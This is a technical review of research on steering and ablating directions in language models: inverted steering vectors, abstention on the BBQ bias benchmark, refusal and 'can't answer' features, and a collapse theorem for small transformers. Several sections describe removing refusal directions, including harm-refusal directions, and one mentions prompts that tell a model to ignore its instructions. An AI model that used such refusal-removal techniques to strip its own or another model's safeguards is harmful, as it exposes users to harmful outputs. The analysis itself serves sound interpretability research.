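Plain subtraction moves "problem" from last place to first only because the word's direction points away from publishing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in Steerling-8B, a model Guide Labs trained to have a labelled direction for each of thousands of concepts. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely.

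They correct this by subtracting α × ReLU(v·W), which leaves the scores of words with a negative alignment unchanged. Eldan and Russinovich use the same gate in their formula for making a model forget Harry Potter. With the gate, "the" and "problem" keep their original ratio of 2.7 to 1, and the model's second choice becomes its top choice. Gated suppression therefore resembles a fallback more than plain subtraction does, although here the aim is to remove "journal".

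The gate may not solve the whole problem. Madsen and colleagues apply it to the final scores, but they also subtract the direction from the activity in earlier layers without a gate. They set the strength of that subtraction according to the word most aligned with the concept, which limits how far any word's score can fall but not how far an opposed word's score can rise.

The arithmetic is exact only if engineers subtract the direction just before the model computes its final scores. If they subtract it earlier, the remaining layers transform the change and can even reverse it.

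### Directions that work backwards

Engineers often find a direction for a concept by taking the model's average activity on texts that show the concept and subtracting its average activity on texts that don't. This direction is good at detecting the concept, but adding it to the model's activity doesn't necessarily produce more of the concept.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature, labeled "gender bias awareness", responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic pointed out that such labels describe the texts that activate a feature, which may not match the feature's effect on the output.

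In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) later found the same mismatch in directions chosen for how well they detect a concept. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between words, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards) and corrigibility (accepting correction). For each concept, they steered with one direction at a time, at more than 40 strengths.

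Torop and colleagues found a direction in Qwen that ranked wealth-seeking answers above the alternatives 97% of the time, but adding more of it made the model less wealth-seeking. They found at least three such inverted directions in each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. Inverted directions are therefore widespread, but this doesn't show what share of directions are inverted, because the researchers picked out the three strongest in each combination. They also discarded any steering strength at which over 80% of answers were the same option, so these reversals are not collapses onto a single answer.

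*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction can have the wrong effect on particular inputs even when, unlike an inverted direction, it has the right effect on average. In earlier work that Torop and colleagues cite, this happened on 3% to 50% of inputs.

Torop and colleagues can identify most inverted directions without generating text. They add the direction in one head and measure whether later heads register more or less of the concept. If the later heads register less, the direction is probably inverted. This test correctly classified 81% of the 90 inverted and regular directions they had selected.

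They then used the test to correct inference-time intervention, a standard method that steers many heads at once. Flipping the sign for heads that seemed inverted improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. It helped in all 20 experiments on Gemma and Olmo and in 7 of 10 on Qwen.

Without steering, 71% of Gemma's answers were truthful. When the standard method was meant to raise truthfulness, the figure stayed at 71%, and when it was meant to lower truthfulness, the figure rose to 75%. With the flips, steering raised the figure to 82% and lowered it to 65%, as intended. The rise to 75% is about 16 of 412 questions and could be chance, but the standard method clearly failed to lower truthfulness.

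Torop and colleagues don't establish why some directions are inverted. One possibility is that these directions belong to heads that suppress the concept. Such a head would be active whenever the concept is present, and subtracting its direction would weaken the suppression and so strengthen the concept.

### Steering towards "unknown"

On BBQ, a steered model can lower its bias score simply by abstaining more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, measured how much this matters in five small models. They found a direction that separates stereotyped answers from non-stereotyped ones, and steered with

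h′ = h − α(h·v)v

where v has a length of 1 and h·v is how much of the direction the activity contains. A strength of 1 removes the direction exactly. In their main test, Li and colleagues used a strength of 8. Activity containing 2 units of the direction then ends up with 2 − 8 × 2 = −14, so the intervention reverses the direction and makes it seven times as strong.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, this lowered the bias score for ambiguous questions in all 11 categories. The score for disambiguated questions, which leaves out "unknown" answers, fell in only eight categories, and on average it fell a seventh as much.

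Li and colleagues also checked 250 ambiguous and 250 disambiguated questions in six categories. Steering changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous questions, where that is correct, and on 20.8% of the disambiguated ones, where it is wrong.

| Category | Ambiguous questions moved to "unknown" (of 250) | Disambiguated questions moved to "unknown" (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 199 | 208 |
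| Gender identity | 69 | 82 |
| Physical appearance | 34 | 11 |
| Disability | 25 | 3 |
| Age | 11 | 1 |
| Nationality | 8 | 7 |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the steered model abstains almost uniformly. Religion and gender identity account for 290 of the 312 disambiguated questions whose answers changed. In the other four categories, the model switched to "unknown" more often when that was correct.

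Li and colleagues report that accuracy on disambiguated questions in the religion category fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. However, their appendix lists 48.4% as the unsteered average for all six categories, so the unsteered accuracy for religion may have been different. The six-category average fell only to 42.1%. Even 48.4% is low, since a model that ignored the facts and picked one of the two people at random would score 50%.

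The size of the religion effect also depends on the sample. The share of all ambiguous religion questions that the model answered with a person fell by 36 percentage points, from 84.5% to 48.5%. But when Li and colleagues fitted the direction on half of the question templates and tested it on the rest, "unknown" answers about religion rose by only 1.5 points.

The extra abstention hid an increase in bias. The ambiguous score for religion barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives the bias among its answers, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148.

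General damage probably contributed to the switch. One disambiguated question asks which of two friends is a religious extremist. Before steering, the model gave each token of "The Muslim friend" a typical probability of 43%. After steering, "Not known" ranked first with a typical probability of only 0.1%, because the other two answers were even less likely. If the model had been free to write anything, it would probably have written something else. In another test at the same steering strength, its MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 31.8%; guessing would score 25%.

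Li and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test. Across 99 settings, abstention accounted for a median of 4% of the change in stereotyped answers. In 17% of settings, it accounted for more than half. The same effect can occur without steering. When they told the unsteered model to abstain, "unknown" answers to ambiguous questions about age rose from 2.1% to 23.4%, and stereotyped answers fell from 52.1% to 32.4%.

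The most promising result in Anthropic's older study could have the same explanation. Turning up a feature for neutrality lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories but may also have slightly reduced accuracy. Both would happen if the model answered "unknown" to more of the disambiguated questions.

Choosing the direction differently avoided most of the problem in Qwen. Li and colleagues measured which small changes in activity would favour the anti-stereotyped answer over the stereotyped one, then removed the part that also affected "unknown". On held-out questions, this changed the rate of "unknown" answers by 0.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the original direction. On questions about age, the method worked about as well without the correction for "unknown", so the benefit seems to come from choosing the direction by its effect on the answers.

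Steering caused another problem in Llama 3.2 by replacing mild stereotypes with stronger preferences in the opposite direction, much as plain subtraction promoted "problem" in the three-word example. The model's abstention rate barely changed in most categories, and its disambiguated bias score fell in all six that Li and colleagues tested. They call this a genuine change of preference, but an unbiased model scores zero, and steering often pushed the score well below that, in one category from 0.083 to −0.381. In five of the six, the score ended further from zero than it began.

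### Suppression that works

Steering can suppress a concept without making the model incoherent. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained directions specifically to control what a model writes. Their method, RePS, uses 72 pairs of answers for each concept, one with the concept and one without. Training rewards the first answer when the direction is added and the second when it is removed:

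h′ = h − ReLU(h·v)v

where v again has a length of 1. If the activity contains 3 units of the direction, this leaves 0. If it contains −1, it stays at −1. The removal step therefore never pushes the model past zero, as a strength of 8 did in Qwen.

To test suppression, Wu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 prompts that asked them to mention a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steered with a negative strength. A language model then gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for avoiding the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so it is zero if any mark is zero.

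RePS scored about 1.03 on both the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. A written instruction to avoid the concept scored higher, at 1.30 and 1.26, but was easier to defeat. In a second test, with 20 formatting and content rules, users told the model to ignore its instructions. Written instructions placed before the user's message scored 0.43 and 0.28, while RePS scored 0.87 and 0.73.

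Directions trained for their effect on the output seem to steer better. In one set of tests on adding concepts in the smallest Gemma 2 model, RePS scored 0.756, while directions made by subtracting averages scored 0.297 and SAE features scored 0.177.

These scores don't measure how generic the answers became, so they don't rule out a fallback. A story set in San Francisco that leaves out the bridge could get full marks whether it describes the cable cars or a street that could be anywhere. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests for side effects by comparing a steered model's language quality, abilities and safety with the original's. A fluent, relevant but generic answer might pass those tests too.

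Other attempts at suppression have had smaller effects. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) describes subtracting directions for biases such as agreeing with the user's suggested answer. This corrected about 15–20% of the bias for some types, but harmed some answers that were already right.

Success in one model may not carry over to another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. One of them, function vectors, is meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without seeing examples. With the default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy that five examples gave. Searching for better settings raised this share to 52%. These methods add or improve abilities, so the results aren't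 direct evidence about suppression, but they are a reason to test each model separately.

### Which failures are fallbacks

None of these failures meets all three conditions for a fallback.

| Result | Answers depend less on the input | They move towards a measured base rate | Targeted behaviour gets worse | Most likely description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed words in Steerling-8B | Not measured | Not measured | No | Side effect of subtraction |
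| Inverted directions | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | Sign error |
| "Gender bias awareness" in Claude 3 Sonnet | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, when turned up | Sign error |
| Religion in Qwen 2.5 | Yes | No | Yes, among the questions it answered | Abstention and general damage |
| Reversed preferences in Llama 3.2 | Not measured | No | Yes, in five of six categories | Too much strength |

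The religion results for Qwen come closest to showing a fallback on base-rate priors. The steered model answered "unknown" to most of the sampled questions, whether or not the text contained the facts, and its remaining answers became more stereotyped. But "unknown" wasn't its usual answer before steering, when it named a person in 84.5% of ambiguous religion questions. "Unknown" is the correct answer to half of BBQ's questions, but that is the benchmark's base rate, not the model's. The case for a fallback would be stronger if the unsteered model also chose "unknown" when filler text replaced the story and the question.

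## Removing refusal or the option to abstain

Steering made Qwen 2.5 answer "unknown" to questions about religion that it had previously answered. Engineers sometimes want the opposite, a model that declines less often. A model that declines to guess may still favor one answer, and removing the tendency to decline would expose that preference. If the favored answer is a stereotype or the most common answer, the result would look like a fallback, even though the model already favored that answer before the change.

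Suppose a model gives "unknown" a probability of 70%, the stereotyped person 20% and the other person 10%. If it always outputs its most probable answer, it outputs "unknown" every time. If that option is removed and the other two keep the same ratio, the stereotyped person's probability rises to 67%, so the model outputs that answer every time. Stereotyped answers go from 0% to 100%, although the relative probabilities of the two people haven't changed.

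### Three reasons to decline

A model can decline because a request is harmful, because it lacks the knowledge or because the question is ambiguous. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared these reasons by building pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that gives a reason to decline.

| Reason | Prompt to decline | Matching prompt to answer |
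|---|---|---|
| Harm | How to pick a front-door lock | How to draft a weekly meal plan |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented novel) | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |

When the model stops declining, its answers should differ across these cases. It may well know the answer to a harmful request, so there is no particular reason to expect it to fall back on a base rate. If asked who wrote an invented novel, it has nothing to recall and would probably guess a typical author's name. If a question could refer to several films, it might assume the best-known one. BBQ's ambiguous questions are similar, but the likely assumption is a stereotype.

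Itai and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They found a direction for each of three reasons to decline (harm, missing knowledge and ambiguity) and tested it on 128 new pairs. Subtracting a direction made the model decline less often for that reason, while subtracting random directions had no clear effect. They measured the overlap between directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.19 for harm and missing knowledge, which means a push along the harm direction carries about a fifth of its strength along the missing-knowledge direction. It was 0.16 for missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 for harm and ambiguity. Random directions typically came within 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but real.

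That was enough to cause side effects. Changing the ambiguity direction also changed how often the model declined for lack of knowledge, but it did not affect refusals of harmful requests. Changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of declining. In one example, Itai and colleagues weakened the harm direction and asked the model who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a film. Before the change, the model had failed to recall the character, but afterward it named "Emily Lacey", an actress who doesn't exist.

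Removing refusals of harmful requests may therefore also remove some of a model's caution about things it doesn't know, where base-rate guesses are most likely. The overlap may be larger in other models. Itai and colleagues cite a study of three models in which refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge shared one dominant component. But the automated judge Itai and colleagues used recorded only whether the model declined, so we can't tell from their figures whether the answers that replaced refusals were typical, stereotyped or nonsense.

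### The "can't answer" default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a factual question. They found that it declines by default:

1. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features.
2. An unfamiliar name activates them further.
3. A familiar name activates known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

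The "can't answer" features thus inhibit answering, and the known-entity features switch them off. Haiku answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologised that it had no record of him.

When the researchers activated the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named what they call a "seemingly random" sport, in some cases chess. A model that had fallen back on the most common answer should have named something like football. But they don't report how often each sport came up, and a model picking sports in proportion to their popularity would occasionally name chess too. They also had to push the features far beyond their normal activity, which could have distorted the answers.

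The default to decline can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, so his name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. Suppressing those features strongly made it decline. The wrong answer resembles a base rate for a narrow group, since a well-known deep learning paper is a reasonable guess for a deep learning researcher. But this is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

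Gemma 2, the model family that showed prior collapse, has similar features. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) compared names of basketball players, films, cities and songs that were known to the model with names that were not. One SAE feature responded to known names of all four types and another to unknown ones. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts. When asked when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, the model replied that he was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

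That date is plausible for an athlete, but only a test with many made-up players could show whether the model's invented dates cluster around a typical year. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals and did not analyse the invented answers. They also found that the unknown-entity feature both triggers refusals and weakens the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name, so removing it could restore access to real facts as well as expose guesses.

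### Taking away the "unknown" option

A simpler way to see what a model would have guessed is to remove "unknown" from the list of answers. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, did this on BBQ with quantized models, which use less precise numbers to save memory. They quantized ten small models in five ways each, and 26 of the 50 resulting configurations gave fewer biased answers than the original model. But when "unknown" was an option, 20 of those 26 also chose it more often than the original did on questions where the text contained the answer.

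SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, changed the most. After one kind of quantization, its biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points and its over-abstention rose by 16.0. Correct uses of "unknown" rose by 11.3 points, but overall accuracy fell by 0.4, so the model must have lost almost 12 points of correct answers on the disambiguated questions.

The reverse happened in a Qwen3 model of the same size. After 4-bit quantization, it over-abstained less and gave more biased answers in all 11 categories, and biased answers rose by an average of 3.2 points. This fits the idea that abstention had been hiding biased guesses, but quantization changes the whole network, and the model's accuracy also fell by 3.5 points. Many of the effects depended on the prompt's wording. Both bias and over-abstention moved in the same direction across all five wordings in only 12 of the 50 configurations.

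Paxton and colleagues then repeated the questions that the models had answered with "unknown", this time with only the two people as options. They don't report an overall percentage of stereotyped answers, but the choices were far from random. The pattern across categories was almost the same with two different prompts (correlations of 0.96 and 0.89) and after 4-bit quantization (at least 0.97).

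Paxton and colleagues charted how often the models gave the anti-stereotyped answer to negative questions and the stereotyped answer to the others. The rates were consistently high for questions about race and socioeconomic status. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both rates tended to rise with model size. Paxton and colleagues suggest that removing the "unknown" option reveals stereotypes.

Under BBQ's definitions, though, the two rates measure the same choice. "The boy" is the anti-stereotyped answer when the question is who is bad at maths, and the stereotyped answer when the question is who is good at maths. A model that scores high on both rates is choosing the same group whatever the question. That looks more like a default to one group than like a stereotype, and BBQ's bias score would not reflect it. Nobody has compared this default with a measured base rate.

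In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested larger models. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, their ten main models chose "Prefer not to answer" 80–100% of the time when they could. When they had to choose between two answers, they gave the stereotyped one 53–67% of the time. Nine of the ten favored the stereotyped answer more strongly when forced to choose than in the few answers they gave when they could abstain. On the paper's other benchmarks, when a model answered despite being able to abstain, it mostly gave the same answer as when forced.

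The models had been told to reason step by step. When they were asked for a direct answer instead, all ten leaned less towards the stereotype on BBQ, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose it 51% of the time, down from about 62%. A forced guess may therefore come partly from the reasoning, rather than being something the model had already settled on before it declined to answer.

### When abstention is optional

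Some models give stereotyped answers even when they could abstain. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six decision models, which give each option a probability so that software can act on the most probable one. On 570 ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, TypeSafe's Jev always chose "unknown". The other five models named a person 8–61% of the time, and 59–81% of those answers named the stereotyped person, though the 59% result was not clearly different from an even split.

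These are answers the models gave freely, so they may not represent the guesses that other models withhold. Another of Havinga's results gives closer evidence about withheld guesses. The makers of IBM's granite-switch advise users to ignore answers below a certain confidence, which in effect adds abstention from outside the model. Granite-switch named a person 347 times, and 76% of those answers fitted the stereotype. Of the 212 answers that passed the confidence filter, 85% fitted it, so the 135 that the filter removed must have fitted it only about 62% of the time.

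The same calculation gives about 70% for two other models, Perplexity's pplx-decider and Cloudflare's clef-flash. In all three models, the withheld guesses leaned towards the stereotype, but less than the confident answers did. A fourth model, Liquid AI's d1, showed the reverse, as did most of the larger models on BBQ.

Havinga also tested the effect of removing the option to abstain. The models had to guess who wrote each of eight children's phrases that contained no clue to gender. When the options were a girl, a boy or a non-binary child, clef-flash chose the girl 85% of the time. With "can't tell" as a fourth option, it chose "can't tell" every time.

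When forced to choose, clef-flash defaulted to "girl", since the phrases gave it nothing else to go on. This default did not match the real-world base rate, because about half of children are girls, and it did not come from the original model, which chose "girl" 51% of the time. Taking only the most probable answer also exaggerated the default. On average, clef-flash gave "girl" a 59% probability over "boy", but 89% of its boy-or-girl answers were "girl". Gemma 2 also gave only its most probable answer in the education test, so a modest shift in probability towards "Bachelor" could have made its answers similarly uniform.

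Models can also abstain when they have usable evidence, so forcing them to answer need not make them fall back on a base rate. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems in which half the conclusions were true and half were false. When "Unknown" was an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Without that option, they solved about 66% of the problems on which they had abstained, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" led to almost as much abstention, so the models were partly reacting to the presence of a third option.

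Removing an answer option leaves the network unchanged, so its "can't answer" features may be just as active as before. Ablating a feature changes the calculation itself and can affect other things, such as how the model retrieves facts. Forced choice can therefore suggest what a model would guess, but it can't show what the model would do after an ablation.

### Cultural answers behind a refusal

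One study that suppressed refusal directly found specific answers behind it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about attitudes in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They focused on 29 questions about sensitive topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance. When a model refused, they looked at the probabilities it had given to the possible answers at that moment and calculated the average answer. They then compared it with the average answer of people in that country:

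score = 1 − |model's average − survey average| / length of the scale

If the survey average is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model's average is 2.5, the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8.

On the sensitive questions, the answers the models withheld scored 0.718 and the answers they gave freely scored 0.690. The difference is small, but withheld answers scored higher in 19 of 23 aligned models. It disappeared on a broader set of 222 questions, although the overall distribution of withheld answers was still closer to the surveys. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7% over three stages of training, while the answers it gave became no less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", in which training blocks an answer without erasing it.

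They then weakened a direction linked to refusal in Llama 3.1 during generation. The model stopped refusing and, they report, gave the answer its probabilities had already favoured. If it had fallen back on a general default, it should have answered as it does when a prompt names no country. For most of the models they compared, answers to prompts that named no country were unlike those for any of the 16 countries.

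This is a counterexample to the idea that removing refusal exposes a generic answer, but the evidence from altered models is limited. The test had 20 questions per setting, and the unaltered model refused only three of them. At one setting, more than half of the altered model's answers were incoherent. In a separate test on Llama, removing the refusal direction was not clearly better at reducing refusals than removing random directions, so general disruption may be enough to stop the model from refusing.

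The answers behind a refusal may also be less specific than they seem. Zahraei and colleagues found that the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions when asked in English and 66.5% when asked in Arabic, although the surveys show real differences between these countries. Some of the hidden answers could therefore be regional defaults, which would still be base rates, but for a narrower group than everyone.

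### The missing test

Nobody seems to have removed refusal from a model and measured whether its answers became more stereotyped or moved towards the most common answer. Experiments that changed a model's activations or weights mostly counted refusals. The experiments that counted stereotyped answers changed the answer options or the model's numerical precision instead.

BBQ would suit such a test if "unknown" remained an answer option. Suppose a model names a person more often after losing its refusal direction. If the stereotyped share of those answers stays the same, abstention was only hiding guesses the model would already have made. If the share rises but the model still answers correctly when the text gives the answer, the refusal direction probably also suppressed stereotypes. If the model names the same group whatever the question, even when the text contradicts it, and that group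 matches a default measured beforehand, the model has probably fallen back on a base rate.

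## A small transformer that loses a conditional rule

In most of the cases so far, nobody could work out beforehand which answer the altered model should fall back on. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) and a companion paper avoid this problem by studying small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on a puzzle with one right answer and one predictable wrong answer. The puzzle requires choosing between two rules, and after ablation some of the networks applied the same rule almost every time.

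### A lookup task with two formats

The network's input is three pairs of symbols, each a key and its value, followed by a marker and one more symbol. Depending on the marker, that last symbol is either the key to look up or a key encoded by a fixed substitution, which the network has to undo before looking up the key.

Suppose the substitution writes A as B, B as C and C as A, and the three pairs are A–7, B–4 and C–9.

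| Marker | Symbol shown | Key to look up | Right answer | Predictable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | B | B | 4 | 7 |
| Inverted | B | A | 7 | 4 |

A network that ignored the marker would answer 4 both times if it always took the symbol literally, or 7 both times if it always undid the substitution. Neither rule gives 9, so if an ablated network often answered 9, the ablation would probably have caused general damage. The real task works the same way but uses keys and values from a set of eight symbols.

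Khemais trained five networks with four layers each. All of them reached at least 95% accuracy in both formats before any ablation.

### The collapse theorem

The theory treats a network's activity on an input x as a sum:

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)·v₁ + α₂(x)·v₂ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, and α(x) is how much of it one component adds for input x. F₀(x) is everything else. Khemais calls the components that help choose between the rules "carriers". A carrier is either an attention head or an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately.

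A score s(x) decides the answer. It is the network's raw score for the literal answer minus its raw score for the inverted one, so a positive number means a literal answer. The theory assumes that this score depends linearly on the activity. Each carrier then contributes its own amount, and removing some carriers simply subtracts their total, q(x):

score after ablation = s(x) − q(x)

The theorem concerns a matched pair of questions, a in the literal format and b in the inverted format. A working network gives a a positive score and b a negative one. After the ablation, both questions receive the average of their two original scores if, and only if, two conditions hold:

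1. The removal is symmetric, so q(a) + q(b) = 0.
2. The removal takes away the whole contrast between the questions, so q(a) − q(b) = s(a) − s(b).

Suppose the scores are +3 and −1, so their average is +1 and the contrast is 4. To meet both conditions, the ablation must subtract 2 from the first score and add 2 to the second, which makes both scores +1. The network now answers both questions literally, so it always gets the first one right and always gives the same wrong answer to the second.

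If the scores had been +1 and −3, both would have become −1 and the inverted rule would have survived. The outcome depends on which question the network originally answered by the wider margin. The formula has no term for how often each format appeared in training.

An asymmetric ablation can also remove the whole contrast. If it subtracts 5 from the first score and 1 from the second, the scores of +3 and −1 both become −2. The network still treats the two questions alike, but it now inverts both, even though the original scores averaged +1, which favoured the literal rule.

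Real ablations never meet the two conditions exactly, so Khemais also derived a version with some tolerance. Call the average of q(a) and q(b) the imbalance, and call whatever contrast survives the leftover. Both questions are certain to get the answer the original average favoured if

|average score| > |imbalance| + ½ × |leftover|

With an average of 1, an imbalance of 0.3 and a leftover of 1, the scores become 1.2 and 0.2. Both are still positive, so the literal rule survives. A pair of questions that passes this test has what Khemais calls a certificate.

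### Five trained networks

Khemais edited each network's weights to remove the four to six directions in which the carriers' activity differed most between the formats. Khemais ran up to three ablations on each network, which removed the strongest carrier, all the carriers in the first layer, or all the carriers. The table gives the highest rate of the predicted wrong answer across these ablations.

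| Network | Inverted answers to literal questions | Literal answers to inverted questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 47% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% |
| 4 | 87% | 20% |
| 5 | 93% | 97.7% |

Before ablation, the networks that Khemais checked never gave these wrong answers. After ablation, three of the five networks clearly fell back on a single rule. The other two, networks 2 and 3, gave the predicted wrong answer less than half the time, even under the most effective ablation.

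Network 5 could collapse to either the inverted or the literal answer, depending on what Khemais removed. With a single direction removed from one attention head, the network gave the inverted answer to 93% of literal questions and still answered 96.3% of inverted questions correctly. When Khemais removed that head's direction together with the MLP in the same layer, the network gave the literal answer to 97.7% of inverted questions and answered 99.7% of literal questions correctly.

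This is the study's best evidence against equating collapse with a return to a base rate. Both tests used the same network, training data and frequency of each format. The two ablations still left opposite rules in place, and at most one of those rules can have been the more common one.

The imbalance explains how the direction could reverse. In the second ablation, the imbalance was 6.3 and the average score was 4.2, which is enough to push both scores to the other side of zero. Removing the head also changes the MLP's input and therefore its output, an interaction the additive theory leaves out.

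Similar interactions occur in pretrained models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. They replaced the activity of attention heads with activity from a prompt containing other names. Replacing the activity of all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name less than replacing that of only the 26 heads known to handle the task. A component's individual score therefore may not predict the effect of removing it along with others, as engineers do when they ablate the top 100 features in a layer.

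### Patching and ablation measure different things

Khemais used activation patching, the copying method from the Llama 3 experiments, to find the carriers, and ablation to remove them. If β is how strongly a carrier's direction affects the score, the two interventions change the score of question b by different amounts:

patching from a into b: β × [α(a) − α(b)]

ablating in b: −β × α(b)

The effect of patching depends on how much the carrier's activity differs between the two questions, while the effect of ablation depends only on how active the carrier is on one question. So a carrier can have a large effect under one intervention and a small effect under the other.

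Suppose two carriers in a network each add 1 to the score of a literal question and subtract 0.5 from the score of an inverted one, and nothing else contributes. The scores are then 2 and −1. Patching one carrier into the inverted question replaces its −0.5 with +1, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating that carrier only removes the −0.5, so the score rises to −0.5 and the answer stays right. An engineer who tried only patching would conclude that either carrier controls the answer, while one who tried only ablation might conclude that neither matters.

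Another network trained on the same task behaved similarly. Copying the output of its first-layer MLP from one format into the other flipped the answer 85% of the time. But after Khemais ablated the same MLP, the network still answered 57% of the questions correctly. Correct and literal answers together made up 99.3% of answers, so about 42% were literal answers to inverted questions. The network had partly lost the rule for when to invert, but it could still look up a value. General damage would have produced many more answers that were neither correct nor literal.

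Patching also gives more control over what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. Copying activity between them affects only components that treat the two landmarks differently. Zeroing a component can also remove information that both prompts need, such as the fact that the sentence is in English or is about a location.

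Even so, zeroing a component doesn't always do more harm than swapping in its output from another prompt. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", which it correctly completed with "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP's output with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Across 500 pairs of prompts, swapping this MLP's output had 2.3 times as much effect as zeroing it, on a measure based on squared changes in the score. The MLP ranked ninth of 24 components by the effect of zeroing, but first by the difference between the effects of swapping and zeroing.

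The earlier experiments on race and education therefore can't be used in place of each other. Inserting a representation of race into Llama 3 tested the effect of changing the information, while zeroing Gemma 2's education features tested the effect of losing it. A model could respond strongly to a change in information and hardly at all to its loss, or the reverse.

### How often the theorem applies

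Khemais tested all 39 possible combinations of carriers in the five networks, with 120 matched pairs for each. Only 10.0% of these cases qualified for a certificate, but in 44.5% the network gave both questions the answer favoured by the original average, so the certificate missed most of the collapses.

The certificate is strict because the average of a positive and a negative score tends to be small. The average was typically 8% of the original contrast, while the imbalance was 14% and the leftover 21%. Combinations with more certified pairs tended to collapse more often (a rank correlation of 0.66), so the certificate might serve as a rough warning. It was most successful with the single-head ablation in network 5, where it covered 71.7% of pairs and 96.7% collapsed.

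Khemais also looked for an interaction size above which the additive theory stops working. The interaction is the gap between the score the theory predicts and the score the edited network gives. In the first 14 combinations, the theory's predictions were accurate whenever the largest gap was below 6.78 and inaccurate whenever it was above 9.95, and no combination fell in between. But when Khemais applied this rule to all 39 combinations, using new questions, nine broke it and seven fell between the two values. Three of the original 14 moved from one group to the other when Khemais measured them again.

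The larger the interaction, the less often the theory predicted the network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais withdrew the threshold but kept this overall trend, which was more reliable.

A second task gave similar results in a smaller, three-layer network. After one marker, the model had to return the value that went with a key, and after the other, the key that went with a value. Adding more components to an ablation sometimes changed which rule survived here too. However, only two components met the original standard for a carrier, so Khemais had to lower it. After some of the larger ablations, up to 47.5% of answers fitted neither rule, so removing too much can do more than switch the model between the two rules.

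### The same test on a pretrained model

A network trained on a puzzle with two rules may be unusually likely to behave as the theory predicts. Khemais therefore looked for a similar choice in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's general-purpose chat model. Of four tasks chosen in advance, only one gave a clear contrast for all five of its examples. In this task, the model reads that one of two people gave something to the other and must name the recipient. Swapping the giver and the recipient reverses the right answer.

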